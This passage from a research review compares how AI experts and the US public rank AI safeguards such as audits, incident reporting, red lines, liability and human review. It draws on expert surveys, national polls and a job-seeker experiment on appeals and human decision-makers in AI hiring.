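If participants had picked their ten measures at random, each measure would have appeared in about 37% of the selections. Audits appeared much more often than that. The numbers of participants who picked incident reports, whistleblower protections and risk assessments were only about one person apart, so the order of these three isn't meaningful.

The best safeguard also depends on the harm. 75% of the surveyed experts supported restricting what a deployed model can do, for instance by keeping it off the web, for CBRN threats, but only 33% did for bias. Deep access for vetted researchers, such as permission to inspect a model's internal workings, came first for bias. A regulator concerned with hiring software could reasonably choose different measures from one concerned with pathogens.

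Experts' effectiveness ratings can also differ from their priorities. Deep access for researchers scored at least as high as whistleblower protections for every risk, yet far fewer experts put it in their top ten. Perhaps those who had already chosen audits thought researcher access would add little, whereas an employee can reveal things that no outside tester would find. Prohibiting high-stakes applications received middling ratings, but 46% of experts put it in their top ten. Uuk and colleagues warn that some of these differences may just be inconsistent answers to a complicated survey.

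In their comments, many experts compared incident reporting to the systems used in aviation, and several wanted it to cover near misses as well as actual harm. One worried that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. The main doubts about audits were that auditors lack standard methods and might not be independent.

### Why training and unlearning scored low

Harmlessness training, which adjusts a model to prevent unsafe behavior, scored near the bottom for every risk except bias. So did unlearning, which is meant to remove a particular ability from a model, such as designing pathogens. These low scores don't show that either technique is useless.

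Much of the lack of agreement on unlearning came from experts who were unsure. Depending on the risk, 25% to 30% answered "I don't know", and the agreement figures count them as not agreeing. Half the panel thought unlearning would reduce CBRN threats, or two-thirds of those who gave an answer other than "I don't know". Experts were more skeptical in their comments, writing that the technique was immature, that a model might recover what it had lost, and that nobody can neatly remove something as diffuse as bias.

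Harmlessness training was more familiar, so unfamiliarity explains less of its low score. Major developers already used it, so some experts may have thought a legal requirement would add little. The experts were also judging the models of summer 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Opinions about technical methods can go out of date quickly, while the case for protecting whistleblowers has probably changed less since then.

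### An earlier panel that agreed with almost everything

A forerunner of this survey shows that experts reveal little about their priorities when they don't have to choose. In spring 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported how 51 of 92 invited specialists viewed 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI means AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide range of mental tasks.

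Only 4.5% of all ratings expressed any disagreement. Risk assessments before release, third-party audits and tests for dangerous capabilities each had 98% agreement. The median participant finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement. As with the public's rating scales, so many answers were near the top that the survey could barely separate the leading measures.

The survey was more informative about the practices experts rated lowest. On a scale from −2 to 2, telling other AI companies about a planned release averaged 0.4, and avoiding sudden jumps in capability averaged 0.6. Notifying the people a model might affect averaged 0.9, and 22% of respondents said they didn't know whether companies should do it.

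Both panels strongly favored audits and risk assessments, but the second survey isn't an independent check on the first. Uuk and colleagues cite the earlier survey as a source for 15 of their 27 measures, and Dreksler helped write both papers. A good safeguard missing from the first list could easily be missing from the second too.

### Who should act, and how much it might help

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, gave experts more time to reconsider. Its 272 participants came from 37 countries and gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of everyone's answers and anonymous comments, and could change their ratings. This lets people who misread a definition correct themselves while real disagreements remain. But the forms were pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, which made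 it easier to keep a rating than to change it.

The study is mainly about risks and responsibility. Safeguards appear only in a scenario called "pragmatic mitigations", in which organizations and governments make cost-effective efforts to address the risks. Participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 under this scenario and under a business-as-usual scenario with no additional safeguards. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

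| Source of catastrophe | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

For these four risks, the experts expected safeguards to remove roughly 40% to 60% of the danger. Even with safeguards, their probability estimates remained at 5% or more for all 24 risks. These estimates may be too high, since specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried. The proportional drop is probably less sensitive to such a bias, but it can't be attributed to any particular measure because the scenario didn't name any safeguards. One expert may have imagined mandatory audits and another an international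 treaty. Saeri and colleagues kept the scenario vague to avoid anchoring people on numbers, such as a share of GDP, whose practical meaning would be unclear.

Participants were more specific about who should act. On a scale from 1 to 5, they typically rated the responsibility of developers and governance bodies at 4 or 5 for most risks, but that of the users and other affected people they considered most vulnerable at only 2 or 3. One participant compared this to social media, where users share false stories but platforms are better placed to stop them.

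A responsibility score combines whether someone ought to act, whether they are able to, and whether they contribute to the harm. A developer might get a 5 because it caused a problem that only a government can now fix. The scores therefore help identify who should be involved, but a legislator would still have to work out what to require of each party.

Saeri and colleagues argue that a safeguard built into a general-purpose model could reduce many risks at once, because the same model might help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. Their examples include filters and techniques for aligning a model with human goals. The panel surveyed by Uuk and colleagues viewed filters fairly favorably but had much less confidence in harmlessness training. Experts may agree that developers should act but disagree about whether changing the model is the best approach.

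### Fixed limits or more reporting

A red line is a limit that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a company crosses it. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and asked about red lines for systems that can do AI research themselves. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided on whether red lines were a good response.

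Even supporters saw practical problems. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger, while a broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", captures the danger better but is hard to measure. Some doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance. Others worried that a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would achieve nothing.

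Skeptics often preferred transparency. They suggested requiring companies to report how far they have automated their own research, and letting outsiders see more of how companies use unreleased models. Many expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves, which makes reporting more valuable. According to the paper's abstract, "almost all" participants favored transparency-based measures, but the body identifies only five who clearly preferred them to red lines. Both can be true, because people can want more reporting without wanting it to replace red lines.

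These doubts are compatible with the survey of 27 measures, in which 51% to 78% of respondents agreed that risk limits would be effective. Those respondents had to assume competent enforcement, whereas the interviewed researchers doubted that anyone could define and enforce the limits.

Experts also value some transparency measures much more than others. The panel put incident reports near the top and the registration of large training runs near the bottom. Incident reports describe something that has gone wrong, whereas a registered training run may never cause any harm. A policymaker who hears that experts favor transparency should ask what companies would report, and to whom. Reporting can also help governments enforce red lines, because they can't respond to violations they don't know about.

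### Which experts disagree

In the 2023 survey, company staff supported rules for AI companies more strongly than the other two groups did. Their average agreement, on the scale from −2 to 2, was 1.54, compared with 1.36 for people at think tanks and nonprofits and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues found the gaps between company staff and the other two groups statistically significant, but their test pooled all the ratings, up to 50 per person, so a few people who gave high ratings throughout could have strongly influenced the result. They found no significant difference between the groups on any single practice. The staff who answered may also have been more interested in safety than their colleagues.

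In the interviews, Field and colleagues found a clearer divide between company researchers and academics, though it was more about the future of AI than about safeguards. Company researchers regularly discussed with colleagues how AI might speed up its own development, while academics were more skeptical of explosive growth. Someone who expects slow progress has less reason to want emergency powers, so the two groups could recommend different safeguards even if they cared equally about safety.

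There is very little evidence about governance specialists as a separate group. The closest available group is the think tank and nonprofit staff in the 2023 survey. None of the 25 interviewees had a governance job. The two large panels included governance specialists, but the published results don't show how their answers differed from everyone else's.

Field of expertise made a larger difference. Uuk and colleagues' percentages imply that 17 of the 29 AI safety specialists put gradual release (starting with few users and expanding as confidence grows) in their top ten, compared with 14 of the other 47 experts. Only 2 of the safety specialists chose risk assessments before training begins, compared with 24 of the other experts. These assessments came fourth among the other experts but tied for last among the safety specialists.

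The gap on gradual release might be chance, since there are many measures to compare, but the gap on early assessments is too large to be chance. Several experts commented that nobody can yet reliably predict a model's dangers before training it. Safety specialists may know more about these difficulties, or the other experts may have been thinking of harms that are easier to foresee. Either way, safety specialists made up 38% of the panel, and a different mix of experts would have produced a different ranking.

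When research fields disagree about a safeguard, they often disagree about the conditions under which it works. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to analyze the 163 papers in their collection that engage with the other field or combine ideas from both. The papers endorsed the risk or safeguard in question in 71% of cases, accepted it with conditions in 26%, and rejected it in only 1%. One condition is that a safeguard against one harm mustn't worsen another. For example, methods for reducing toxic language have made some models more biased against marginalized groups. The survey of 27 measures could easily miss such side effects, because respondents would naturally answer "disagree" both for a measure that does nothing and for one that makes matters worse.

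Better evidence would not settle every disagreement. Saeri and colleagues regard disputes about who is vulnerable as largely factual, but disputes about who is responsible as largely normative. For example, whether a company that rents out computing power should be held responsible for what its customers' AI does depends partly on how far along the supply chain one thinks blame should extend.

### Judgment more than measurement

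The panels gave opinions about what would work, and none of these studies measured how safeguards performed in practice. Participants surely drew on research and experience, and those in the 27-measure survey wrote about 120 pages of comments. But many of their reasons were analogies or general arguments, such as that a company has an interest in finding its own model safe. The comparison with aviation is a good reason to try incident reporting, but we can't infer from it how well reporting would work for AI, where people may never notice a harm or may disagree about whether it was one.

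Uuk and colleagues call for data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes, which could eventually show whether reporting reduces common harms like biased decisions. Catastrophes that have never happened have no record to measure, so assessing safeguards against them will depend more on judgment. Informed judgment can still identify measures that address the wrong problem or that nobody knows how to carry out, but it is much less reliable for choosing between two measures rated a few points apart.

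Real safeguards may also be much weaker than the versions the experts rated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded documents in which 12 companies explain how they manage severe risks. The median score for identifying risks was 16%, and the highest was OpenAI's 32%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have reached only 47%. Most companies monitored two to four kinds of risk without explaining why they chose them, and none published the probability or severity scores needed to rank the risks.

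These grades cover only what companies publish, so the companies' internal work may be better. Still, the 70% to 86% of the panel who considered risk assessment effective did not mean assessments that begin with such a thin account of the risks. A developer or regulator using the ratings should first check how closely the measure it can introduce resembles the one the experts had in mind.

Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study on how effective and practical particular safeguards are. The study would be most useful if the experts rated each safeguard twice, once assuming a competent regulator and once assuming the staff, budget and legal powers that regulators have now.

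## The two sets of priorities side by side

A few studies asked AI experts and the public the same questions, which avoids many of the problems with comparing separate surveys. These studies mostly cover dangers, oversight and the pace of development, and only one tests how people respond to a safeguard. To compare individual safeguards, we have to go back to lists that different researchers wrote for different purposes.

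### Similar worries, except about jobs and human contact

In 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed both the public and 1,013 AI experts. It recruited the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. The table shows the percentage of each group who were extremely or very concerned about four possible effects of AI.

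| Concern | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66 | 70 |
| Less connection between people | 57 | 37 |
| Job loss | 56 | 25 |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55 | 55 |

If priorities followed worries, both groups would want safeguards against false information and bias, and the public would put more weight than experts on protecting workers, but we still wouldn't know which particular safeguards either group wanted. People who fear false information could want labels, fact checking, or fines for developers.

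Overall, 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, but the public wasn't more pessimistic about every occupation. For truck drivers, 62% of the experts and 33% of the public expected job losses. About three-quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers.

The experts were far more optimistic overall, and 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 17% of the public. A little of this gap comes from the mix of men and women among the experts. A positive effect was expected by 63% of the male experts and 36% of the female experts, which implies that about three-quarters of those who answered were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure for experts would have been about 50%.

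The gap on jobs may depend more heavily on which experts researchers ask. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude. According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the work, 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. Over half of the employees, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of the work they do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

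This suggests that Anthropic's staff expect more unemployment than the public does, whereas Pew's experts expected less job loss than the public did. However, AI advanced in the two years between the surveys, and one company's employees are not typical experts. Still, whether experts care less than the public about protecting workers may depend on which experts are surveyed. The key findings of Sacher and colleagues concern capabilities, productivity and jobs, so they do not include a ranking of safeguards to compare with the public's.

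### The same dangers, weighed differently

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of dangers. It reports an October 2023 survey of 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 risks, from monopolies and loss of privacy to human extinction. Respondents estimated how likely each risk was in the next decade or two and how much damage it would do.

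Voters gave higher estimates of likelihood and damage than experts did, but the broad pattern was similar. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilization, were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would do more damage. The clearest exception was misuse, such as terrorist attacks with AI weapons. Relative to other risks, voters rated misuse as more likely and more damaging than experts did. Voters might therefore give higher priority to safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't ask about such safeguards.

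The expert sample was small and may not have been typical. The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published papers at leading machine learning conferences, and only 1.5% agreed to take part. The email's subject line mentioned "Societal-Scale AI Risks", which may have attracted people with strong opinions about those risks.

Even if the public and experts agreed on an application's risks and usefulness, they might disagree on whether it was worth having. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments in AI, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. The experts considered the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. The researchers also estimated that, in judging the developments overall, the public gave perceived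 risk half as much weight as perceived benefit, while the experts gave it a third as much.

Many safeguards make a system safer but less useful, so this difference could lead the public and experts to disagree about whether to use a safeguard even if they agree completely about what it does. Suppose a safeguard lowered a system's perceived risk by 2 points and its perceived benefit by 0.8 points. For the public, the lower risk would be worth 2 × 0.5 = 1 point of benefit, more than the 0.8 points lost. For the experts, it would be worth only 2 × 0.33 = 0.67 points, so they would prefer the system without the safeguard.

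That example goes beyond the evidence, since people rated whole developments, not changes to a system. The weights are also averages over 71 very different scenarios. Each person rated only 15 of them, so each scenario received about 25 expert ratings, too few to tell whether the weights differ between, say, medicine and warfare.

### More oversight, but by whom?

Pew found that 55% of the public and 57% of the experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. They could have had different kinds of control in mind, such as a setting that turns off an AI feature, a right to refuse the use of their data, or a person who makes the final decision.

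The two groups also had similar views on regulation. About six in ten US adults and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. It seems people can want regulation without being gloomy about AI. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI, so at least 41% worried about too little regulation without being mainly concerned about AI itself.

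Majorities of both groups had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (62% of the public and 53% of experts) or in companies to use it responsibly (59% and 55%). Experts differed more among themselves about companies than they did from the public. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, almost the same share as the public, compared with 39% of those in private business.

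Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked voters and experts to choose one option for who should manage most of the risks: AI companies, national governments, or a combination of treaties, intergovernmental bodies and nonprofits. More than half of each group chose the combination. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose companies, so these voters were, if anything, more willing than experts to leave the job to companies. The voter figures are rough because weighting them to match the electorate reduced the sample's precision to that of about 140 people, with a margin of error of around eight points.

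The majority who chose the third option weren't necessarily enthusiastic about international bodies. In a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that only 20% trusted international bodies to make decisions about AI, the same share as for the federal government. The share was 15% for AI companies and 43% for independent experts. Perhaps people picked the third option in 2023 because it was the only one that avoided both companies and governments. It included nonprofits, so it could appeal both to people who wanted an independent laboratory to audit models and to people who wanted a treaty.

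Technical researchers may want less regulation than the experts in Pew's survey. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The questions were about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that can perceive or feel things from their own point of view. Among the public, 66% agreed that governments should pass regulation now, while the researchers split 41% to 40%. The topic is more speculative than those in Pew's survey, which could explain some of the researchers' reluctance. The samples also differed, because Pew drew its experts from conferences that included ones on policy and ethics.

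Both groups were more supportive of action by developers, with 85% of the public and 68% of the researchers agreeing that developers should implement safeguards now. Dreksler and colleagues point out that the statement didn't specify which risks the safeguards would address or whom they would protect. The result is better evidence that few people want developers to wait than that people support any particular measure.

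Much less evidence compares the public's and experts' views on human involvement. Brauner and colleagues describe interviews that Jensen and colleagues conducted with 25 members of the US public and 20 AI experts. Both groups wanted human oversight of AI, especially where the stakes are high, as in health care. The interviews show that both groups can favor oversight, but they included too few people to show how highly either would rank it.

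### A clear disagreement about pace

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked what we should do about risks from advanced AI, and offered only four answers: speed up progress, keep the current pace, slow down, or pause indefinitely. Voters leaned toward slower development and experts toward the current pace or a faster one. The two groups differed much more on this question than on who should manage the risks.

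The question did not include other safeguards. A person who wanted strict audits but no slowdown could only choose to keep the current pace, the same answer that someone who wanted no safeguards at all would give. The answers therefore show that voters are more willing to slow AI down, but not that they would choose a slowdown over audits.

Dreksler and colleagues found a similar gap over whether to build systems with subjective experience. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never build them and 31% disagreed. Among researchers, only 17% agreed and 59% disagreed. But only 31% of the public supported a government ban, while 41% opposed one. Some people seem to think developers should choose not to build these systems, but that the law shouldn't forbid it.

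These comparisons date from 2023 and 2024. The public's general mood has hardly changed since then. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 51% in August 2024. The experts' mood may have changed more, since they follow the technology closely and AI has advanced a great deal.

People who use AI heavily fall between the public and the experts. About 6% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey used AI every day both at work and in their private lives. Like the experts, they were much less likely than other people to want development slowed or stopped. But 74% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, about the same as the 71% of everyone surveyed. These users are mostly young, male and quick to adopt new technology, so we can't conclude that using AI changed their minds about its pace.

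### What a promise of safeguards is worth

Dreksler and colleagues also tested how much safeguards matter to each group. They asked people to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Some respondents learned nothing more, some learned that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences for the AI less likely, and some learned that it had none. Everyone then rated their support for the project, and the table shows the percentage who supported it somewhat or strongly.

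| What respondents learned | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 42 | 54 |
| The company had safeguards | 48 | 56 |
| The company had no safeguards | 21 | 22 |

Promising safeguards raised average support only slightly, by 0.21 points among the public and 0.02 among researchers on a scale from −2 to 2. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant effect when they analyzed the two groups together. Telling respondents there were no safeguards lowered average support much more, by 0.74 points among the public and 1.12 among researchers.

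One explanation is that people assume a company has safeguards unless they hear otherwise. Another is that bad news makes more of an impression than good news. In either case, announcing a safeguard may win a company less support than it hopes, but it could lose a lot of support if people discover that it has none.

Support for the project was higher with safeguards than without, by 0.95 points among the public and 1.14 among researchers, and chance could explain the gap between the two groups. Safeguards therefore seem to matter about equally to both, although researchers supported the project more to begin with. But these safeguards protected the AI from suffering, not people from harm. Someone who doubts that AI could suffer might respond much more strongly to a safeguard against fraud or injury.

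### Comparing the lists

None of these studies had both groups rank a list of safeguards, so the next table combines separate sources. The expert column shows the share of the 76 experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues who put each measure in their top ten of 27, except in the rows on human review and the pace of development, which use other sources. If the experts had chosen at random, each measure would have received about 37%. In the last column, "good" means both groups answered the same question, "fair" means they answered different questions about a similar safeguard, and "poor" means the safeguards differed. "None" means one side has no usable answer.

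| Safeguard | Lay standing | Expert standing | Sources | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Participants open to riskier AI agents if a person approves their actions | Interviewees want oversight where stakes are high | Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab; Brauner and colleagues | Poor |
| Human control | 86% want an off switch | 45% chose risk limits that trigger a halt | AI Policy Institute; Uuk and colleagues | Poor |
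| Teaching people | Tied for second among top-rated proposals | Not on the list | Barnett and colleagues; Uuk and colleagues | None |
| Changing the model | Rarely in polls | 17% chose harmlessness training | Uuk and colleagues | None |
| Monitoring | Checks for harm after release in the top quarter of 136 statements | 42% chose filters | Collective Intelligence Project; Uuk and colleagues | Poor |
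| Content labels | Transparency, mostly labels, tied for second | Not on the list | Barnett and colleagues; Uuk and colleagues | None |
| Incident reports | Alerts to the public averaged 6.3 to 6.5 out of 7 for agreement | 55% chose reports and security information sharing | Barnett and colleagues; Uuk and colleagues | Poor |
| Third-party audit | 29% put independent watchdogs in their top three | 64% chose audits before release | Anthropic; Uuk and colleagues | Fair |
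| Redress | 47% put legal liability in their top three | Not on the list | Anthropic; Uuk and colleagues | None |
| Limits on uses | Bans on AI in news writing rated low | 46% chose prohibiting high-stakes applications | Barnett and colleagues; Uuk and colleagues | Poor |
| Pace of development | Voters prefer it slower | Experts prefer it faster than voters do | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Good |

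The percentages in different columns can't be compared directly. Experts chose audits more often (64%) than Americans chose watchdogs (29%), but the experts had ten choices and the public had three, so the gap doesn't show that experts care more about outside scrutiny. We can judge a safeguard's priority only by its position within its own list.

The rows for limits on uses may not show a real disagreement. The lay participants rejected bans on AI in news writing, while the experts considered applications where a mistake could be disastrous. A person could easily oppose banning AI in news writing and support banning it in those applications.

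### Agreement on tests and independent scrutiny

Testing before release has some of the strongest support of any safeguard among both the public and experts. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, it was the most popular of the eight measures presented with an argument against them. Most of the experts in Uuk and colleagues' study considered risk assessments before release effective against all four risks. A risk assessment covers more than a test, since it can include judgments about who might misuse a system and how badly, but both groups want companies to look for dangers before releasing a system.

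Independent scrutiny also ranks well with both the public and experts. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic asked people to choose their top three answers to what should happen to ensure that companies develop AI in humanity's interest. Legal liability for harm came first with 47%, followed by putting safety before growth (44%), independent watchdogs "with real power" (29%) and slowing development for safety (27%).

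Two of these answers had no equivalent on the experts' list. Liability wasn't on it, and putting safety before growth is a goal that companies could pursue with almost any safeguard. Without those two answers, both groups rank scrutiny first. The public puts independent scrutiny only two points ahead of a slowdown, while the experts put audits well ahead of any limit on AI. The public's order might have been different if liability hadn't been an option, because people who chose it could have chosen a slowdown instead.

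The public seems to care as much about independence as about scrutiny itself. In the lay media study, audits by independent third parties scored far higher than audits by the government, and in Anthropic's survey, more people trusted independent experts than trusted any other group. The experts also preferred outside auditors, though many worried that auditors might depend on the companies that pay them. A public authority could address both concerns by choosing auditors from outside government and paying them with a fee charged to developers.

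The public and experts may disagree about how much power oversight requires. An auditor can find a serious problem but have no authority to stop the release. Someone who chose a watchdog "with real power" might consider such an audit inadequate, while an expert who rated audits highly might also want a regulator to make the final decision. Asking both groups what should happen when a model fails an audit would show how far they agree.

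Whistleblower protection is harder to compare because pollsters seldom ask about it. It was among the experts' favorites, with 54% putting it in their top ten, but it wasn't among the four leading answers in Anthropic's survey. The public and Pew's experts are about equally skeptical of companies, which gives both a reason to want protection for employees who report problems. The public would therefore probably support it, but it's unclear whether people would rank it above audits or liability.

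### Safeguards that experts could not choose

The 27 measures that the experts rated didn't include appeals against AI decisions, compensation for harm, labels on AI content or public education. These measures therefore couldn't rank high, whatever the experts thought of them. A summary that listed audits and incident reports as expert priorities and appeals as a public priority would match the survey results, but it would mislead readers about the experts' views on appeals.

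Uuk and colleagues left these safeguards out because they asked only about what AI developers could do. When software wrongly refuses someone a loan, the bank usually has to hear the appeal, and a school is better placed than a developer to teach pupils about AI. We therefore can't tell from the list how experts would spend a limited budget for protecting people from AI.

Liability is the most important gap, because it was the public's first choice and would apply directly to developers. Respondents could have chosen it so that people who suffer harm can receive compensation, or because companies that expect to pay have a reason to prevent harm. Some may also have wanted to punish companies, since few respondents trusted them.

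Other answers in the same survey suggest that people didn't choose liability just because it sounded good beside the alternatives. When Anthropic asked about government action in eight areas, 49% wanted the government to have a substantial role in liability for harm, behind privacy (56%) and child safety (52%). But Anthropic didn't ask about the details, such as whether victims should have to prove that a developer was careless, or whether the developer should pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Those two rules would affect victims and companies very differently.

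We can't tell how experts would rank liability, because it wasn't on the list they chose from. Some might doubt that a lawsuit could help after a catastrophe, since the damage might exceed what a company could pay. Others, especially those who study discrimination, might rank liability near the top. A researcher could find out by adding liability and appeals to the list and asking the experts to choose their top ten again.

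### Safeguards that the public rarely sees

The options offered to lay people also have gaps. They seldom include reporting safety incidents to a regulator, which experts rank near the top. The public alerts in the lay media study would not replace these reports, because a regulator might be able to use a confidential report of a near miss that a company would never announce to its customers.

Information security, which includes protecting a model from theft and telling other companies about an attack, is even harder to find in the polling. The AI Policy Institute's poll included security standards only in its package of guardrails for data centers, so respondents couldn't choose them separately. Yet Anthropic found that Americans worried more often about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". People with those worries might value information security if someone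 explained that it keeps powerful models away from criminals.

Some of these neglected safeguards could make the public's favorites work better. To get compensation, a person has to know, and be able to show, that an AI system caused the harm. Incident reports and audits can supply that evidence if victims or courts can see it. Compensation, the public's first choice, may therefore depend on measures that few people would think to ask for. A policymaker who treats the two lists as competitors would miss this connection between them.

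Filters, which can block an answer or replace it with a safer one, are another safeguard with many expert ratings but very little evidence of public opinion.

Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) tested the second approach in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*. They had developed a small language model at IBM that rewrites a chatbot's harmful answers to remove problems such as social bias, violence or profanity. One test question was whether the chatbot supported a company's preference for younger programmers. A good rewrite would have to remove any endorsement of age discrimination while still answering the question.

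The 57 participants first rated rewritten answers for fairness and relevance without seeing the originals. They then compared pairs of original and rewritten answers. Participants marked answers down for small grammatical errors and favored rewrites that kept the original meaning and context. Their ratings also varied with their native language and experience working with AI.

A filter can therefore remove the harm and still leave people dissatisfied. Developers who measure only how much harmful content gets through would miss that dissatisfaction, and a poorly designed filter might push users toward a chatbot with weaker protections. But the participants didn't compare filters with other safeguards, so their ratings can't show how much priority filters deserve.

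The results also provide little evidence about lay people. Of the 57 participants, 49 had experience with AI, and those who joined the live sessions included software engineers, designers and data specialists. The eight without AI experience are too few to show whether ordinary users would judge the rewritten answers differently.

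## Human review, explanation and appeal in decisions about individuals

People most clearly want a human involved when AI helps decide something about them, such as whether they get a job, loan, welfare benefit or medical treatment. In a June 2026 Johns Hopkins University poll, more than 70% of respondents wanted the right to deal with a human in medical, legal, educational and government settings.

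Many Americans would go further than requiring human review and keep AI out of such decisions entirely. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which summarizes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% thought AI should have no part in it. If a human made the final decision, only 34% would let AI assist with hiring and 26% with parole.

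In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 81% of Americans wanted both AI and a human to read their medical scans, even if the AI had proved more accurate than the human. 14% wanted only a human, and 3% only AI. The people who chose both may believe that a doctor and an AI together make fewer mistakes than either does alone, so their answer doesn't show that they would give up accuracy to have a doctor involved.

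### What job seekers chose

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, made people weigh a human's involvement against accuracy. They recruited 1,919 US job seekers through Prolific, about three-quarters of whom said that AI had evaluated them before. In a conjoint experiment, each person saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one they would rather have evaluate them. Six features varied at random:

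- **Who decides:** the AI alone, a human choosing among applicants who pass the AI's screening, or a human who receives the AI's suggestions.
- **Error rate:** the system wrongly rejects 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.
- **Explanation:** none, or a "meaningful" one.
- **Human option:** whether applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start.
- **Appeal:** whether a human will look again at a rejected application.
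- **Bias audit:** whether an independent body checks the system for bias.

Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised a system's chance of being chosen by 28.5 percentage points. The table shows how much each of the other features added and how that compares with the effect of cutting errors. The first two rows use a system in which the AI decides alone as the baseline.

| Feature | Points added | Share of the effect of the error cut |
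|---|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides | 28.7 | 101% |
| AI screens first, human decides | 25.7 | 90% |
| Appeal to a human | 15.6 | 55% |
| Human option from the start | 12.9 | 45% |
| Explanation | 12.8 | 45% |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 | 24% |

Putting a human in charge of the decision affected people's choices about as much as sparing 20 of every 100 qualified applicants a wrongful rejection. Wang and colleagues make this comparison only for human involvement, and they warn that the effects aren't exchange rates. The effects are averages that combine strong and weak preferences, so calculating that an appeal is "worth" 11 points of error wouldn't show an employer how many extra mistakes a typical applicant would tolerate in return.

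The preference for a human seems widespread. Among people who saw systems both with and without a human, 77% chose those with one at a higher rate, although this figure is rough because each person made only eight choices. An appeal didn't substitute for a human decision-maker, since it added at least as much support when a human already made the decision as when the AI decided alone.

The two versions of human involvement protect applicants very differently. If the AI screens first, the human sees only the applicants who pass, so nobody reads the applications the AI wrongly rejects. Yet job seekers valued this version 90% as much as they valued the cut in errors. An employer could gain most of the goodwill of a human decision while leaving the AI's rejections unchecked.

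### Is an appeal only a way to fix mistakes?

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people value these procedures only because they correct errors. If so, people should value an appeal more when there are more errors to correct.

If job seekers believe that an appeal catches half of all wrongful rejections, they would expect it to save 5 out of 100 qualified applicants when the error rate is 10%, and 15 when it is 30%. In the experiment, each percentage point of error changed a system's chance of being chosen by about 1.4 points. An appeal should therefore raise that chance by about 7 points at the low error rate and 21 at the high one, a difference of 14 points.

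The actual increase was 0.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.2. The effects of the other three procedures also barely changed, rising by 0.5 points for the human option, 1.0 for explanations and 1.2 for audits. Before seeing the data, Wang and colleagues had decided to treat any change of less than 5 points as negligible, and all four results met that test. The exception was human involvement, which added 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest. This drop also counts against the error-correction account, but it wasn't statistically significant in another standard model.

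So people probably value procedure for more than the errors it corrects. They may also see an appeal as a matter of respect, or want some power over a company that judges them. But job seekers may instead have doubted that appeals would work well at a company whose software made so many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the software was better than its stated error rate.

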